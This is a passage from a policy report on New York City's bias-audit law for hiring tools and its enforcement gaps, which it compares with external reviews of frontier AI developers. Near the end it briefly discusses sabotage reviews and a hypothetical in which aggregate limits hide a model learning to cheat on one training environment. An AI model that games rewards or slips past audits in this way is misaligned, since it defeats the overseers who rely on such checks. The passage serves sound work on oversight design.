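Auditors also have some freedom to choose their data. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor may leave out certain periods, as long as the audit discloses the omission. Even a disclosed omission may have been chosen for convenience. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model that gives the best-looking result. They also cite interviews in which auditors said they had struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let others cherry-pick.

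The formula is sound arithmetic, but the law needed to be equally precise about which applicants to count.

#### How many employers complied

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used any automated tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the scores. Wright and colleagues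 call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. This may help explain why the published results looked good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 different audit reports that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8.

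The audits remained hard to find. The city has no public collection of them, and some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, so readers could not see whether the results had changed. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies used software to manage job applications, although the law would not cover all of it.

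The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants had little chance of knowing whether an employer's tool was covered. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

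#### Why the audits do not reach training

An impact ratio shows how a tool affected a group of applicants but doesn't explain why. A ratio of 0.75 might result from training on a company's past decisions that favoured men, from a badly chosen objective, or from a real difference between the people who applied. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the law doesn't require the employer to adopt any of them.

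Even an auditor who wanted to find the cause usually couldn't. The law applies to employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors, who train the models. Wright and colleagues explain that neither the employer nor the auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data. AstraZeneca's auditors met the same obstacle. The city chose to regulate employers partly because it has authority over companies that hire people in New York, but not over software firms based elsewhere.

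### Reviews at frontier developers

Frontier developers train their own models and so could in principle show an auditor everything, but reviewers have had to accept much less. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own answers when it reviewed the company's sabotage report, much as AstraZeneca's auditors relied on what managers told them. Still, METR worked from a detailed list of assumptions, so if an answer later proves wrong, people can see which part of the argument depended on it.

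Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's grading mistake came closer to an audit of training, but neither Redwood nor METR judged whether a training run had stayed within a limit set before it began.

New York's experience suggests how such a limit could fail. Suppose a rule allowed a developer to reward at most 1% of attempts improperly. The developer might train a model in 100 environments, with the same number of attempts in each, and improperly reward 60% of attempts in one environment and none in the others. The overall rate would be 0.6%, so the run would pass even though the model had learnt to cheat in one environment. A better rule would set a limit for each environment, specify who draws the sample, and count any attempt missing from the log as a failure.
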